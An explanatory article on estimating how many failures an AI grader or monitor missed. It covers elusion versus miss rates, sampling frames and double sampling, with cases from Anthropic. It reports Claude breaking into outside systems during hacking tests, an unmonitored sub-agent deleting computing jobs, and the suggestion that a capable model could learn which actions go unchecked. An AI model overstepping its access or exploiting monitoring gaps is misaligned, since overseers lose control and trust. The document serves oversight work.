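# Auditing unflagged AI outputs to estimate how many failures a grader missed

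## Why a count of flagged failures is too low

An audit of unflagged outputs estimates how many failures an automated check on an AI system has missed. Companies and researchers who run a language model at scale cannot read everything it writes, so they leave most of the reading to a grader, a program that flags some outputs as failures. The grader may be a small purpose-built classifier, a second language model that acts as judge, or a monitor that watches an AI agent at work. Depending on the system, a failure might be dangerous instructions, a leaked home address or a botched order. Reports often give the number of flagged outputs as the number of failures, which leaves out the failures among the unflagged outputs.

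A grader can miss many failures. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. The agent's automated gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, which implies a failure rate of zero, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. This was partly because the gate failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule. A language model also scored each conversation for quality, and it noted a suspected bug in 125 of a larger set of 220 conversations, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate.

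### Four kinds of output

To identify a failure the grader missed, an auditor needs a more reliable verdict than the grader's. This comes from reference review, a careful and costly judgement of the output, usually by experts. Doctors and statisticians call it the gold standard. The audit treats this judgement as the truth by convention, but experts also make mistakes, and these affect every figure based on their verdicts.

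Suppose an AI system produces 1,000,000 outputs in a month and the grader flags 1,000 of them. Experts give all 1,000 a reference review and confirm 800 as failures; the other 200 were false alarms. Nobody has reviewed the 999,000 unflagged outputs, which contain an unknown number of failures, M. Each output falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the grader flagged it and whether it is actually a failure.

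| | Failure | Not a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 (caught) | 200 (false alarms) | 1,000 |
| Unflagged | M (missed) | 999,000 − M (rightly passed) | 999,000 |
| Total | 800 + M | 999,200 − M | 1,000,000 |

Medical statisticians call caught failures true positives, false alarms false positives, missed failures false negatives, and correctly passed outputs true negatives. The five rates calculated from these four counts differ only in which counts go in the numerator and which go in the denominator. Most confusion about graders comes from mixing up the denominators.

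| Rate | Definition | In the example | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged outputs that are failures | 800 / 1,000 = 80% | positive predictive value |
| Recall | share of all failures that the grader flagged | 800 / (800 + M) | sensitivity |
| Miss rate | share of all failures that the grader did not flag | M / (800 + M) | false negative rate |
| Elusion rate | share of unflagged outputs that are failures | M / 999,000 | false omission rate |
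| Base rate | share of all outputs that are failures | (800 + M) / 1,000,000 | prevalence, richness |

Recall and miss rate add up to one, because the grader either flagged a given failure or did not. Precision is the only one of the five rates that can be calculated without M.

The table also shows that the true number of failures is 800 + M. Since M cannot be negative, the 800 confirmed failures are a minimum. The raw count of 1,000 flags can be too high, because it includes 200 false alarms. If the grader had missed only 50 failures, for example, the true total would be 850. For the same reason, *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the frequency of positive results on an imperfect medical test from the true prevalence of the disease. When failures are rare and the grader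 is far from perfect, however, misses can easily outnumber false alarms, and then even the raw count is too low.

### A tiny elusion rate can go with a large miss rate

The miss rate divides M by the number of failures, which may be a few hundred or a few thousand, while the elusion rate divides M by the number of unflagged outputs, which make up nearly all outputs. In the four rows below, the number of caught failures stays at 800 and only M changes.

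| Missed failures (M) | Elusion rate | Miss rate | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.08% |
| 200 | 0.02% | 20% | 0.10% |
| 800 | 0.08% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 7,200 | 0.72% | 90% | 0.80% |

At M = 800 fewer than one unflagged output in a thousand is a failure, which sounds like an excellent grader, and yet the grader has missed half of all the failures there were. The arithmetic behind this is short. An elusion rate of e means 999,000 × e missed failures, so

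miss rate = (999,000 × e) / (800 + 999,000 × e).

The grader caught 800 failures in a million outputs, so every 0.08 percentage points of elusion adds about as many missed failures as it caught. An elusion rate is therefore useful for judging the grader only when compared with the rate at which the grader catches failures.

Lawyers met the same problem in electronic discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which one side must search its files for relevant documents and hand them over. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, give an example in which a search retrieves 5,000 of 500,000 documents. Half of the retrieved documents are relevant, but the search misses another 2,500 relevant ones. The elusion rate, the share of unretrieved documents that are relevant, is about 0.5%, while the miss rate, the share of relevant documents that were not retrieved, is 50%. They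 add that the elusion rate depends on how selectively the collection was assembled, and that even a search that finds no relevant documents can have a low elusion rate if there were few to find.

In the running example, suppose M = 800 and the month's traffic includes another million harmless outputs, none of which the grader flags. The elusion rate drops from 0.08% to 0.04%, though the grader has caught and missed the same failures as before. With the original traffic, a grader that never flags anything would leave all 1,600 failures among the unflagged outputs. Its miss rate would be 100%, but its elusion rate would be 0.16%, and someone who saw only that figure might well approve the grader.

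Published work can also confuse the two rates. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 44,588 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for private information about the agents' owners. The model flagged 9,601 posts. Human raters then checked a random 361 of the posts it had classified as harmless and found that 6 did disclose private information. The paper reports this as "a robust false negative rate of just 1.7%", but 6 out of 361 is a share of unflagged posts, which makes it an elusion rate. In standard usage, as set out by Ge and colleagues, a false negative rate is the chance of a negative result when the condition is present, which is the miss rate.

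The paper's figures are enough to convert the elusion rate into a miss rate. There were 33,480 unflagged posts, so an elusion rate of 1.7% means about 560 missed disclosures. The raters confirmed 88% of the model's high-confidence flags and 59% of its medium-confidence ones, so it caught about 7,500 disclosures. That gives a miss rate near 7%. For their main results, however, Luo and colleagues counted only the high-confidence flags, to be conservative. This also leaves out roughly 2,000 genuine disclosures among the medium-confidence flags, which raises the miss rate to about 32%. These figures are rough because they rest on only six misses. Luo and colleagues' error made little difference for the grader as first run, because disclosures were common, at nearly one post in five. In the running example, the same 1.7% would mean more than 16,000 missed failures against 800 caught ones, a miss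 rate of 95%.

### What a review of the flagged outputs measures

Many teams start checking their grader by reviewing the outputs it flagged, since there are few of them and someone has to read them anyway to decide what to do about them. This review measures precision. In the running example, reviewers confirm that 800 of the 1,000 flagged outputs are failures and find that the other 200 are false alarms, so precision is 80%. The review can't measure M, the number of missed failures, because none of those failures were flagged. The reviewers would see the same 1,000 outputs and get the same 80% whether M was 0, meaning the grader caught every failure, or 7,200, meaning it caught one in ten. Reading the flagged outputs more carefully or hiring better experts to do it would not help them estimate M.

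Medical researchers have long checked flagged cases more thoroughly than unflagged ones. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that search electronic health records for patients with a given condition. Clinicians then check the results by reading charts. Conditions of interest are often uncommon, so the program flags few patients and leaves very many unflagged. Investigators often read the charts of every flagged patient but only some of the others, or none. This measures precision well, but investigators tend to leave out recall and the other rates that depend on missed patients, or to estimate them from small convenience samples without allowing for how they chose those patients.

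Reviewing a few unflagged outputs can do more harm than reviewing none, because it can produce a misleading estimate of recall. Suppose the grader missed 800 failures (M = 800), and the experts, having read all 1,000 flagged outputs, also read 1,000 unflagged ones drawn at random. They should expect to find about one failure in that sample. If they find exactly one and pool everything they have read, they have 801 failures, of which the grader flagged 800, and they compute a recall of 99.9%. True recall is 50%. The estimate is wrong because they read every flagged output but only about one in a thousand unflagged ones, then treated the pooled set as representative of the month's traffic. Tang and colleagues call this kind of error partial verification bias.

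Dividing the confirmed failures by the grader's recall would give the true total, but an AI grader's recall on the traffic being graded is rarely known. If the grader caught 800 failures, a recall of 50% implies 1,600 in total, and a recall of 10% implies 8,000. Ge and colleagues describe the standard medical version of this correction, which starts from the share of positive tests and assumes that the test's sensitivity and its specificity (the chance that it clears a healthy person) are already known, for instance from the manufacturer. Recall measured on a benchmark may not apply to other traffic, because the benchmark's failures may be easier or harder to spot. Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction breaks down when the grader flags nothing, as in the ordering agent's 100 conversations, because a gate that reports zero gives the same reading for every possible number of defects.

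### Sampling the unflagged outputs

The missed failures are among the 999,000 unflagged outputs, which are too many to read. An auditor therefore draws some of them at random, with known probabilities, as an audit sample for reference review. An audit needs known probabilities because they determine how many outputs each reviewed one represents. In the pooled calculation above, the experts drew 1,000 of the 999,000 outputs, so each had a 1 in 999 chance of being drawn. An output's sampling weight is one divided by that chance, here 999. The single failure the experts found therefore represents about 999 missed failures, which is much closer to the true 800 than the 1 they counted.

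Having a cheap grader read a large sample and applying reference review to a random part of it is called double sampling or two-phase sampling. The method came out of survey sampling and biostatistics. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) recounts that Tenenbein combined a fallible classifier with an exact one in 1970, and that Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that an analysis must account for how the first test's result affects who gets the definitive one. Lawyers later adopted the same kind of sampling for document review. They draw their version, the elusion sample, from the "null set" of documents that no reviewer has read, according to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for specialists in electronic discovery.

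An auditor can sample some unflagged outputs at higher rates than others. Many graders produce a score as well as a verdict, and an output that scored just under the flagging threshold is more likely to be a missed failure than one that scored near zero. The auditor can sort the outputs into groups called strata, for example by score range, and sample each stratum at its own rate. Each stratum then has its own sampling weight.

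Another random sample could have contained a different number of failures, so finding none does not show that M is zero. Auditors therefore often report an upper bound, which is the largest value of M, or of a rate that depends on M, that is compatible with the sample at a stated confidence level. The usual level is 95%, one-sided, meaning that over repeated samples the bound is at or above the true value at least 95% of the time.

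"Double sampling" has a different meaning in industrial inspection, where it is a rule for deciding whether to accept a batch of goods. According to SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans*, the inspector accepts the batch if a first sample contains few defective items, rejects it if there are many, and draws a second sample only if the count falls in between. The inspector examines both samples in the same way, and no grader flags items beforehand, so sample sizes from an industrial double-sampling table do not apply to an audit of unflagged outputs.

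## Deciding which outputs the audit must cover

An auditor can draw a random sample only from a list, which statisticians call the sampling frame. In the running example, the frame was the 999,000 outputs that the grader left unflagged in one month. That figure rests on assumptions about what counts as one output, when the month begins and ends, how to treat repeats, and whether the log holds everything the system wrote. A mistake in any of these can distort the result, and reviewing more outputs won't correct it.

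Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to repeat a search in 2026 because its first list of transcripts was incomplete. It was looking for tests of Claude's hacking skills in which the model had reached the real internet by accident and broken into other people's systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

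An audit of the 141,000 transcripts could not have uncovered that fourth incident, even if experts had read every one without error. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office asked which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Nobody can judge a claim that there were only three without knowing what the runs covered.

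### Outputs with no chance of selection

The audit's bounds do not cover outputs that had no chance of being selected for review. Sampling weights cannot correct for this, because such outputs have no weight and no reviewed output represents them.

Suppose the running example leaves out 50,000 outputs because one product never sent its traffic to the log. An auditor reads 3,000 of the 999,000 logged, unflagged outputs, finds no failures, and computes an upper bound of about 1,000 missed failures. The bound would be the same whether the unlogged outputs contained no failures or 50,000. Reading 30,000 logged outputs without finding a failure would lower the bound to about 100, but the auditor would learn nothing more about the unlogged product. The auditor has to add that product's traffic to the frame or state next to the bound that it excludes the product.

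Unflagged outputs include both those the grader read and passed and those it never read. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the automated monitors that check how its staff use Claude. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on the security blog rud.is, the monitors read a quarter of the potentially impactful actions taken through common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything else. Sampling at the 0.02% rate is inconsistent, so an auditor could not simply give each sampled output a weight of 5,000.

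The monitors skip some traffic. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that it excludes some non-coding use from this monitoring but logs most of it. An auditor can still sample logged traffic that no monitor has read, preferably as a separate stratum because no failures have been removed from it, but cannot sample unlogged traffic. In one incident that rud.is describes, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent started sub-agents that were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff learned of it only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

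According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from 31 August, the company has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents. thezvi would go further and give every output a small random chance of selection, however harmless it looks, partly because a capable model might work out which of its actions nobody checks. This would also help statistically, because an auditor can assign a weight to any output with a known chance of selection above zero.

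### What counts as one output

The unit of an audit can be a single response, a whole conversation, an agent's run at a task, or everything one user did. Social media companies often use views as the unit, so a widely seen post counts for more than one nobody opened. The choice of unit affects both the estimated rates and how well the grader appears to perform.

Suppose the million outputs in the running example are responses from 200,000 conversations, and 800 of those conversations contain two failures each. The base rate is then 0.16% of responses but 0.4% of conversations. Suppose also that the grader flags 800 of the 1,600 failures. If it flags one in each of the 800 conversations, it misses half of the failing responses but none of the failing conversations. If it flags both failures in 400 conversations and neither in the other 400, it misses half of each. When a flag leads someone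 to read the whole conversation, the conversation is the sensible unit to audit. When the grader blocks individual responses before the user receives them, the response is the better unit, because an unflagged failure still reaches the user even if the other failure in the conversation is blocked.

Some failures are visible only across several requests. According to rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because a hacking campaign or an attempt to develop a bioweapon can consist of requests that each look harmless. Reviewers who saw one request at a time would pass them all, and the audit's estimated elusion rate would be zero. Reviewers need the account's history, so the audit's unit has to be the user or account.

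Larger units take longer to review and need careful counting. The runs in the four Anthropic incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model. One incident consisted of four separate runs of the same evaluation against the same target, so the four incidents included seven runs. Both counts are correct, but an auditor calculating a share of all runs must use seven.

An auditor can sample one unit, such as calls, and count another, such as runs, but must then work out each counted unit's chance of selection. Suppose a monitor reads a random 0.2% of the calls that agents make to a model. It has about a 2% chance of reading at least one call from a run of 10 calls, and a 63% chance for a run of 500. Long runs will be overrepresented in the sample, so to estimate a share of runs, the auditor must give the short run a weight of about 50 and the long one a weight of about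 1.6. The auditor must also read each sampled run in full, because reading one call out of 500 is not enough to review the run.

### Time window, duplicates and clusters

The audit should cover a period in which neither the AI system nor the grader changed much. If an update halfway through the month cut the grader's recall from 80% to 20%, and failures were equally common before and after, an audit of the whole month would estimate recall at about 50%, far above the recall of the version still in use. The auditor also needs a rule for runs that cross the start or end of the period, such as assigning each run to the day it started, and must wait until the grader has processed the whole period before listing the unflagged outputs. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, the auditor must draw the sample before then.

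Repeated outputs can be duplicate records of one event or separate events with the same text. If a sub-agent's work appears both in its own log and in the log of the agent that started it, the event has two entries and twice the chance of selection, so the auditor should remove the extra entry before drawing the sample. If 200,000 users received the same standard refusal, those count as 200,000 outputs. Collapsing them into one would shrink the running example's frame from 999,000 to 799,001. With 800 missed failures elsewhere in the frame, the elusion rate would then rise from 0.08% to 0.10% with no change in the grader. The auditor can keep all 200,000 in the frame, have an expert judge the text once, and apply the verdict to every copy, so long as the context does not change whether it is a failure.

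Outputs that are similar without being identical cause a subtler problem. Responses in one conversation, or runs of one evaluation, tend to fail together, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated outputs. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of outputs reviewed from each cluster and ρ (rho) measures how alike the outputs in a cluster are, usually from 0 for unrelated to 1 for always sharing the same verdict. Suppose experts review 3,000 responses, ten from each of 300 conversations, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, and the 3,000 responses provide about as much information as 545 independent ones.

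An auditor who finds no failures cannot estimate ρ from the sample. A cautious auditor assumes ρ is 1 and treats the sample as 300 conversations, which raises the upper bound on the elusion rate from about 0.1% to about 1%. It is usually better to avoid the problem by drawing 3,000 separate conversations and reviewing one random response from each. Responses in long conversations are then less likely to be selected, so they need larger weights.

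### Several filters in a row

Many graders are pipelines in which a cheap filter checks every output and passes the suspicious ones to a more expensive filter. A failure is flagged only if every filter catches it, so the pipeline's recall is the product of each stage's recall on the failures that reach it. If the first filter passes on 50% of failures and the second flags 70% of those it receives, end-to-end recall is 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%.

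Suppose a two-stage pipeline processes a million outputs, 1,600 of which are failures. The first filter passes 20,000 outputs to the second, which flags 700 of them.

| Where outputs end up | Outputs | Failures | Share that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded by the first filter | 980,000 | 800 | 0.08% |
| Discarded by the second filter | 19,300 | 240 | 1.2% |
| Flagged | 700 | 560 | 80% |

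The audit has to sample the discards of both filters, with a separate sampling rate and weight for each. Mistakes are easier to find among the second filter's discards, because there are few of them and failures are fairly common among them. But an auditor who samples only those will estimate 240 missed failures and a recall of 70%, when the true figures are 1,040 and 35%, because most of the missed failures never reached the second filter.

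The multiplication is valid only if the 70% refers to failures that the first filter passed on to the second. If a team instead tested each filter separately on the same benchmark, and the first caught 50% of all failures and the second 70%, the two together could catch anywhere from 20% to 50%, depending on how much their catches overlap. Filters that look for similar signs will probably overlap a good deal, but you can't tell how much from the separate scores.

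Partial coverage lowers recall just as another filtering stage would. A monitor with 90% recall that reads a random 5% of traffic catches 4.5% of the failures. Later stages can also lose failures that earlier ones caught. Anthropic's internal monitors feed a second stage that filters out false alarms and selects about 50 agent runs a week for people to read. According to thezvi's summary of the company's tests, the first stage performed well, while the second cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but lost most of the true failures in two cases.

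When Anthropic repeated its search for incidents, it covered a deliberately broad set of roughly 481 million transcripts, including training environments, sub-agent logs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

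Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence that the search would have found unknown ones. Even if the four had been a random draw from all the incidents in the 481 million transcripts, a search that finds only 47% of incidents would find all four one time in twenty. They were not a random draw, since Anthropic already knew about them and could check that the search caught them. An audit would need samples from the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan set aside and from those that Claude read and cleared. Anthropic mentions neither sample in its summary of the search. But the seven known runs amount to about one transcript in 69 million, so a random sample of any practical size would almost certainly contain none. A list of the test environments that had an open internet connection, taken from network records, would be a much smaller set to sample from and would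 not depend on what the transcripts happened to contain.

### Contractor conversations that skipped the grader

The August *Risk Report* also disclosed that a large body of traffic had never passed through a grader. Anthropic runs classifiers to block responses that could help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags.

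The record of flags was therefore empty, just as it would have been if every exchange had been harmless. Anyone who had built a sampling frame from the classifiers' log would have left out all 133 million exchanges without knowing it. A safer frame starts from a record that exists whether or not the grader runs, such as server or billing data. The auditor can then compare the number of outputs the system produced with the number the grader processed. The comparison has to include every platform. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its previous *Risk Report*, in February.

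After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, scan every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with potential for both good and harmful use, but no clearly concerning misuse.

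Neither The Next Web nor rud.is mentions anyone reading a random sample of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 left unflagged. Without such a sample, the search results can't give an upper bound on the misuse it missed. The 62 readings show that the flags outside red-teaming and Anthropic's own teams were mostly or entirely false alarms. The 30 random readings concern red-teamers, whose job was to ask for harmful content.

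Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is, it also argues that meaningful help with a bioweapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. These points support its conclusion only if nobody spread such a project over many short conversations. The contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each over the eleven months, so an audit should sample contractors and have reviewers read each one's conversations together. Reviewers would also have to read Claude's replies, because Sonnet 5 scanned only what the contractors wrote. rud.is describes the scan as covering retained transcripts, so the bound would not cover any that Anthropic had already deleted.

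## Estimating missed failures from a random subsample

With a complete list of outputs, an auditor can estimate the missed failures in four steps.

1. Run the grader on every output in the list and fix its verdicts before any expert looks. Erdem (1984), in *Three Phase Sampling for Misclassified Binary Data*, warns that changing the cheap classifications afterwards to match the true ones would exaggerate their accuracy.
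2. Have experts review all the flagged outputs, or a random sample if there are too many. The share they confirm as failures is the grader's precision.
3. Draw a random sample of the unflagged outputs and review it in the same way. The share that are failures is the estimated elusion rate.
4. Multiply each rate by the share of outputs it applies to, and add the results:

base rate = (flagged share × precision) + (unflagged share × elusion rate)

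In the running example, experts have confirmed that 800 of the 1,000 flagged outputs are failures. Suppose they then review 15,000 of the 999,000 unflagged outputs and find one failure. The estimated elusion rate is 1 in 15,000, and the estimated base rate is 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 1/15,000, or about 0.087%. The one failure in the sample has a sampling weight of 66.6, so the grader missed an estimated 67 failures and caught 800. The estimated miss rate is 67/867, or about 8%.

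### How far off the estimate could be

Statisticians describe the uncertainty of an estimate by its variance, which measures how much the estimate would differ from one random sample to the next. For the combined estimate,

variance ≈ (flagged share)² × P(1 − P)/a + (unflagged share)² × e(1 − e)/b,

where P is the precision, e is the elusion rate, and a and b are the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs that experts reviewed. Reviewing a large part of either group shrinks its term, and reviewing all of it removes the term. In the example only the second term is left. Its square root, the standard error, comes to about 66 failures, nearly as large as the estimate of 67.

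A common shortcut adds and subtracts 1.645 standard errors to get one-sided 95% bounds. Here it gives a range from −42 to 175 missed failures, and the impossible negative bound is a sign that the shortcut doesn't work with so few failures. The exact method finds M, the number of missed failures, at which a sample of 15,000 would have a 5% chance of containing at most one failure. That value is about 316, nearly twice the shortcut's upper bound. The same method gives a bound when the sample contains no failures.

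Recall is 800/(800 + M), so the upper bound on M gives a lower bound on recall of about 72% and an upper bound on the miss rate of about 28%. The one-sided lower bound on M is between 3 and 4, which corresponds to a miss rate of 0.4%. The interval therefore extends 20 percentage points above the 8% estimate but less than 8 below it. A second failure in the sample would have doubled the estimated number of missed failures to 133, raising the estimated miss rate to 14% and its upper bound to 34%.

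If experts review only some of the flagged outputs, the number of caught failures is uncertain too. Suppose they review 200 and confirm 160 as failures. A simple, cautious method combines a 97.5% lower bound on caught failures (about 738) with a 97.5% upper bound on missed ones (about 371). The chance that either bound is wrong is at most 5%. The upper bound on the miss rate is then 371/(371 + 738), or about 33%.

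The US Department of Agriculture used this kind of sampling to find farms that its annual survey had missed. Survey staff first sorted tracts of land into agricultural and non-agricultural without interviewing anyone, then went back only to the agricultural ones (Sang, Lopiano and colleagues, 2017, *Adjusting for Misclassification*). In 2009 the department took a fifth of its sample and rechecked the tracts that staff had classed as non-agricultural or whose status they had estimated without an interview. It scaled the results up to the whole country and estimated that the survey had missed about 580,000 farms. This assumed that staff had made errors at the same rate in the rest of the sample.

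Staff had classed the land of about 500,000 of those farms as having no agricultural potential. Only 6% of the parcels rechecked in that category were farms, compared with 20% of those classed as non-agricultural with some potential, but the no-potential category was far larger. An audit of only the borderline cases would have found a higher error rate but missed most of the farms.

### Verification bias

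Pooling all the flagged outputs with a small fraction of the unflagged ones makes recall look far too high, as in the earlier calculation that gave 99.9%. This verification bias also makes specificity, the share of non-failures that the grader leaves unflagged, look too low. Among the 16,000 outputs verified here, specificity is 14,999 out of 15,199, or 98.7%, while the estimate for all outputs is 99.98%. If experts verified only flagged outputs, every grader would appear to have 100% recall and 0% specificity.

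Begg and Greenes's 1983 result, that an analysis must account for how the first test affects who gets verified, points to the remedy. The auditor calculates the share of failures separately among flagged and unflagged outputs, where the verified outputs are representative, and then combines the two:

recall = (flagged share × precision) / (flagged share × precision + unflagged share × elusion rate).

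This is valid only if, among outputs with the same verdict, a failure was no more likely to be verified than a harmless output. Suppose users had complained about 20 unflagged outputs, the auditor added all 20 to the sample, and the one failure was among them. That failure would represent only itself, so a weight of 66.6 would be wrong. Those 20 outputs belong in their own stratum, each with a weight of 1. If the auditor deliberately favours some outputs and records their chances of selection, the weights can correct for it.

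The same bias can arise when people use an AI system's own confidence to choose which answers to check. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, point out that reviewing mostly low-confidence answers can underrepresent the errors a model makes confidently. They avoid this by sampling at random within each confidence band and weighting each band by its size. Even badly calibrated confidence scores then don't bias the estimate, because they are used only to sort the answers into groups.

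### Tenenbein's scheme and the cost of reviewing

Tenenbein's 1970 paper on double sampling considered two measuring devices, an expensive one that classifies every unit correctly and a cheap one that makes mistakes. The investigator applies the cheap device to N units and the expensive one to a random n of those N. This differs slightly from the four steps above, because there is a single subsample drawn from everything, instead of separate samples of flagged and unflagged outputs. The maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the base rate that makes the observed counts most probable, is the same combination as before, with precision and elusion rate both taken from the subsample. Erdem restates its variance as

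variance = p(1 − p) × [K/N + (1 − K)/n],

where p is the base rate and K is the reliability of the cheap device. K is the squared correlation between the cheap and true classifications. If K is 1, the cheap device is perfect and only the number of cheap measurements matters. If K is 0, it is useless and only the number of true measurements matters. When the grader costs almost nothing and has read a very large number of outputs, n reference reviews are worth about n/(1 − K) reviews without a grader.

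If failures and false alarms are both rare, K is close to precision times recall. In the running example with 67 missed failures, K is about 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.74, so each review is as informative as nearly four. With 800 missed failures, K is 0.4 and each review is as informative as about 1.7.

The cheapest way to reach a given variance depends on K and on R, the cost of one reference review divided by the cost of grading one output. The best share of graded outputs to review is

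n/N = √((1 − K) / (K × R)),

or everything if the formula gives more than 1. If a review costs 1,000 times as much as running the grader, the best share is 1.9% when K is 0.74 and 3.9% when K is 0.4. This is most useful to a team deciding how much traffic to grade. When the grader has already read the whole month, N is fixed and the auditor only has to choose n.

Double sampling costs less than reference review alone only if K is greater than 4R/(1 + R)². At a cost ratio R of 1,000, that threshold is 0.004, which almost any grader exceeds, but at a ratio of 5 it is 0.56. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) compared designs for medical tests. When the gold standard cost five times as much as a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity, using the gold standard alone gave smaller errors at prevalences from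 10% to 50%.

Erdem extended the scheme to two cheap classifiers, similar to using a fast filter, a slower model judge and experts. In one worked case, with costs in the ratio 1 to 10 to 50, adding the third level cut the variance by 12% for the same budget. When the costs were closer together, at 1 to 1.25 to 2.5, adding the third level raised the variance by 21%.

Tenenbein's single subsample suits common failures better than rare ones. A random 16,000 of the million outputs would include only about 16 flagged ones, so it would give a poor estimate of the grader's precision. If the grader missed 67 failures, the standard error of the estimated total is about 230 failures when experts review a random 16,000 outputs and ignore the grader's flags. Tenenbein's scheme reduces it to about 120. Reviewing all 1,000 flagged outputs and 15,000 unflagged ones, a simple case of sampling some groups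 more heavily than others, reduces it to 66.

### Correcting the raw rate instead

A team that already knows its grader's error rates can estimate the base rate without reviewing any of the month's outputs. The method comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen described it in 1978. The flagged outputs consist of caught failures and false alarms. If the false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the grader flags, then

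flagged share = recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p).

Solving for the base rate p gives

p = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

In the running example with 800 missed failures, the flagged share is 0.1%, recall is 50% and the false positive rate is 0.02%. The formula gives 0.08%/49.98% = 0.16%, the correct base rate.

This correction uses how often the grader gives each verdict to known failures and known non-failures, and these rates can come from a benchmark or an earlier month. The direct audit instead measures how often outputs with each verdict are failures, using the traffic in question.

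When failures are rare, the correction subtracts one tiny number from another, so a small error in either can greatly change the result. Suppose the team estimated the false positive rate on 1,000 harmless test outputs. One false alarm would make that rate 0.1%, equal to the flagged share, and the estimated base rate would be zero. With no false alarms, the estimated base rate would be 0.2%, or 2,000 failures. A test of 1,000 outputs is too small to give an estimate near the true total of 1,600.

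If the flagged share is below the assumed false positive rate, the formula gives a negative base rate. Ge and colleagues set such estimates to zero, which makes the average estimate too high. In one of their simulations, using an imperfect test on 10 people from a population of 100 gave an average estimated prevalence of 13.7% when the true prevalence was 10%. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a 2026 simulation of pandemic surveillance, found that low prevalence and poor tests produced many estimates of zero and a skewed distribution among the rest. The estimates were unreliable unless prevalence was at least moderate.

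Estimating recall also requires a set of failures. At a base rate of 0.16%, finding 100 failures by reviewing random outputs would take about 62,500 reviews. A team can collect failures with less effort from past incidents or by writing test cases, but these have the same weakness as a benchmark's failures.

### Corrections for model judges

Several recent papers adapt these methods to language models that act as judges. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the share of answers that a judge accepts as correct (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, 2026). They estimate the judge's two error rates from a calibration set, a smaller collection of answers labelled by both people and the judge. Their confidence interval allows for uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test set. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers,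 the judge recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. The interval around its raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected interval did about 95% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also ask whether it would be better to ignore the judge and have the people who label the calibration set estimate accuracy directly. Suppose the judge recognises correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, q. At q = 95%, the corrected judge estimate has lower variance than the direct one only if the true accuracy is between about 6% and 94%. At q = 99%, the range is about 1% to 99%. A 99% accurate judge would therefore be worse than no judge for estimating a failure rate of one in a thousand this way. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between pairs of answers, was good enough to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was good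 enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

For large samples, their condition amounts to K > 1/2 in Tenenbein's notation. Labelling n random outputs and using them only to correct the judge's raw rate gives a variance of p(1 − p)(1 − K)/(K × n), even if the judge reads unlimited outputs. Tenenbein's estimate gives p(1 − p)(1 − K)/n, which is always smaller for an imperfect judge. The labelled outputs are a random sample of the traffic, so they contain direct evidence of the failure rate, which the correction doesn't use. When K is 0.4, the correction needs 2.5 times as many reviews as Tenenbein's estimate for the same variance, and 1.5 times as many as reference review alone.

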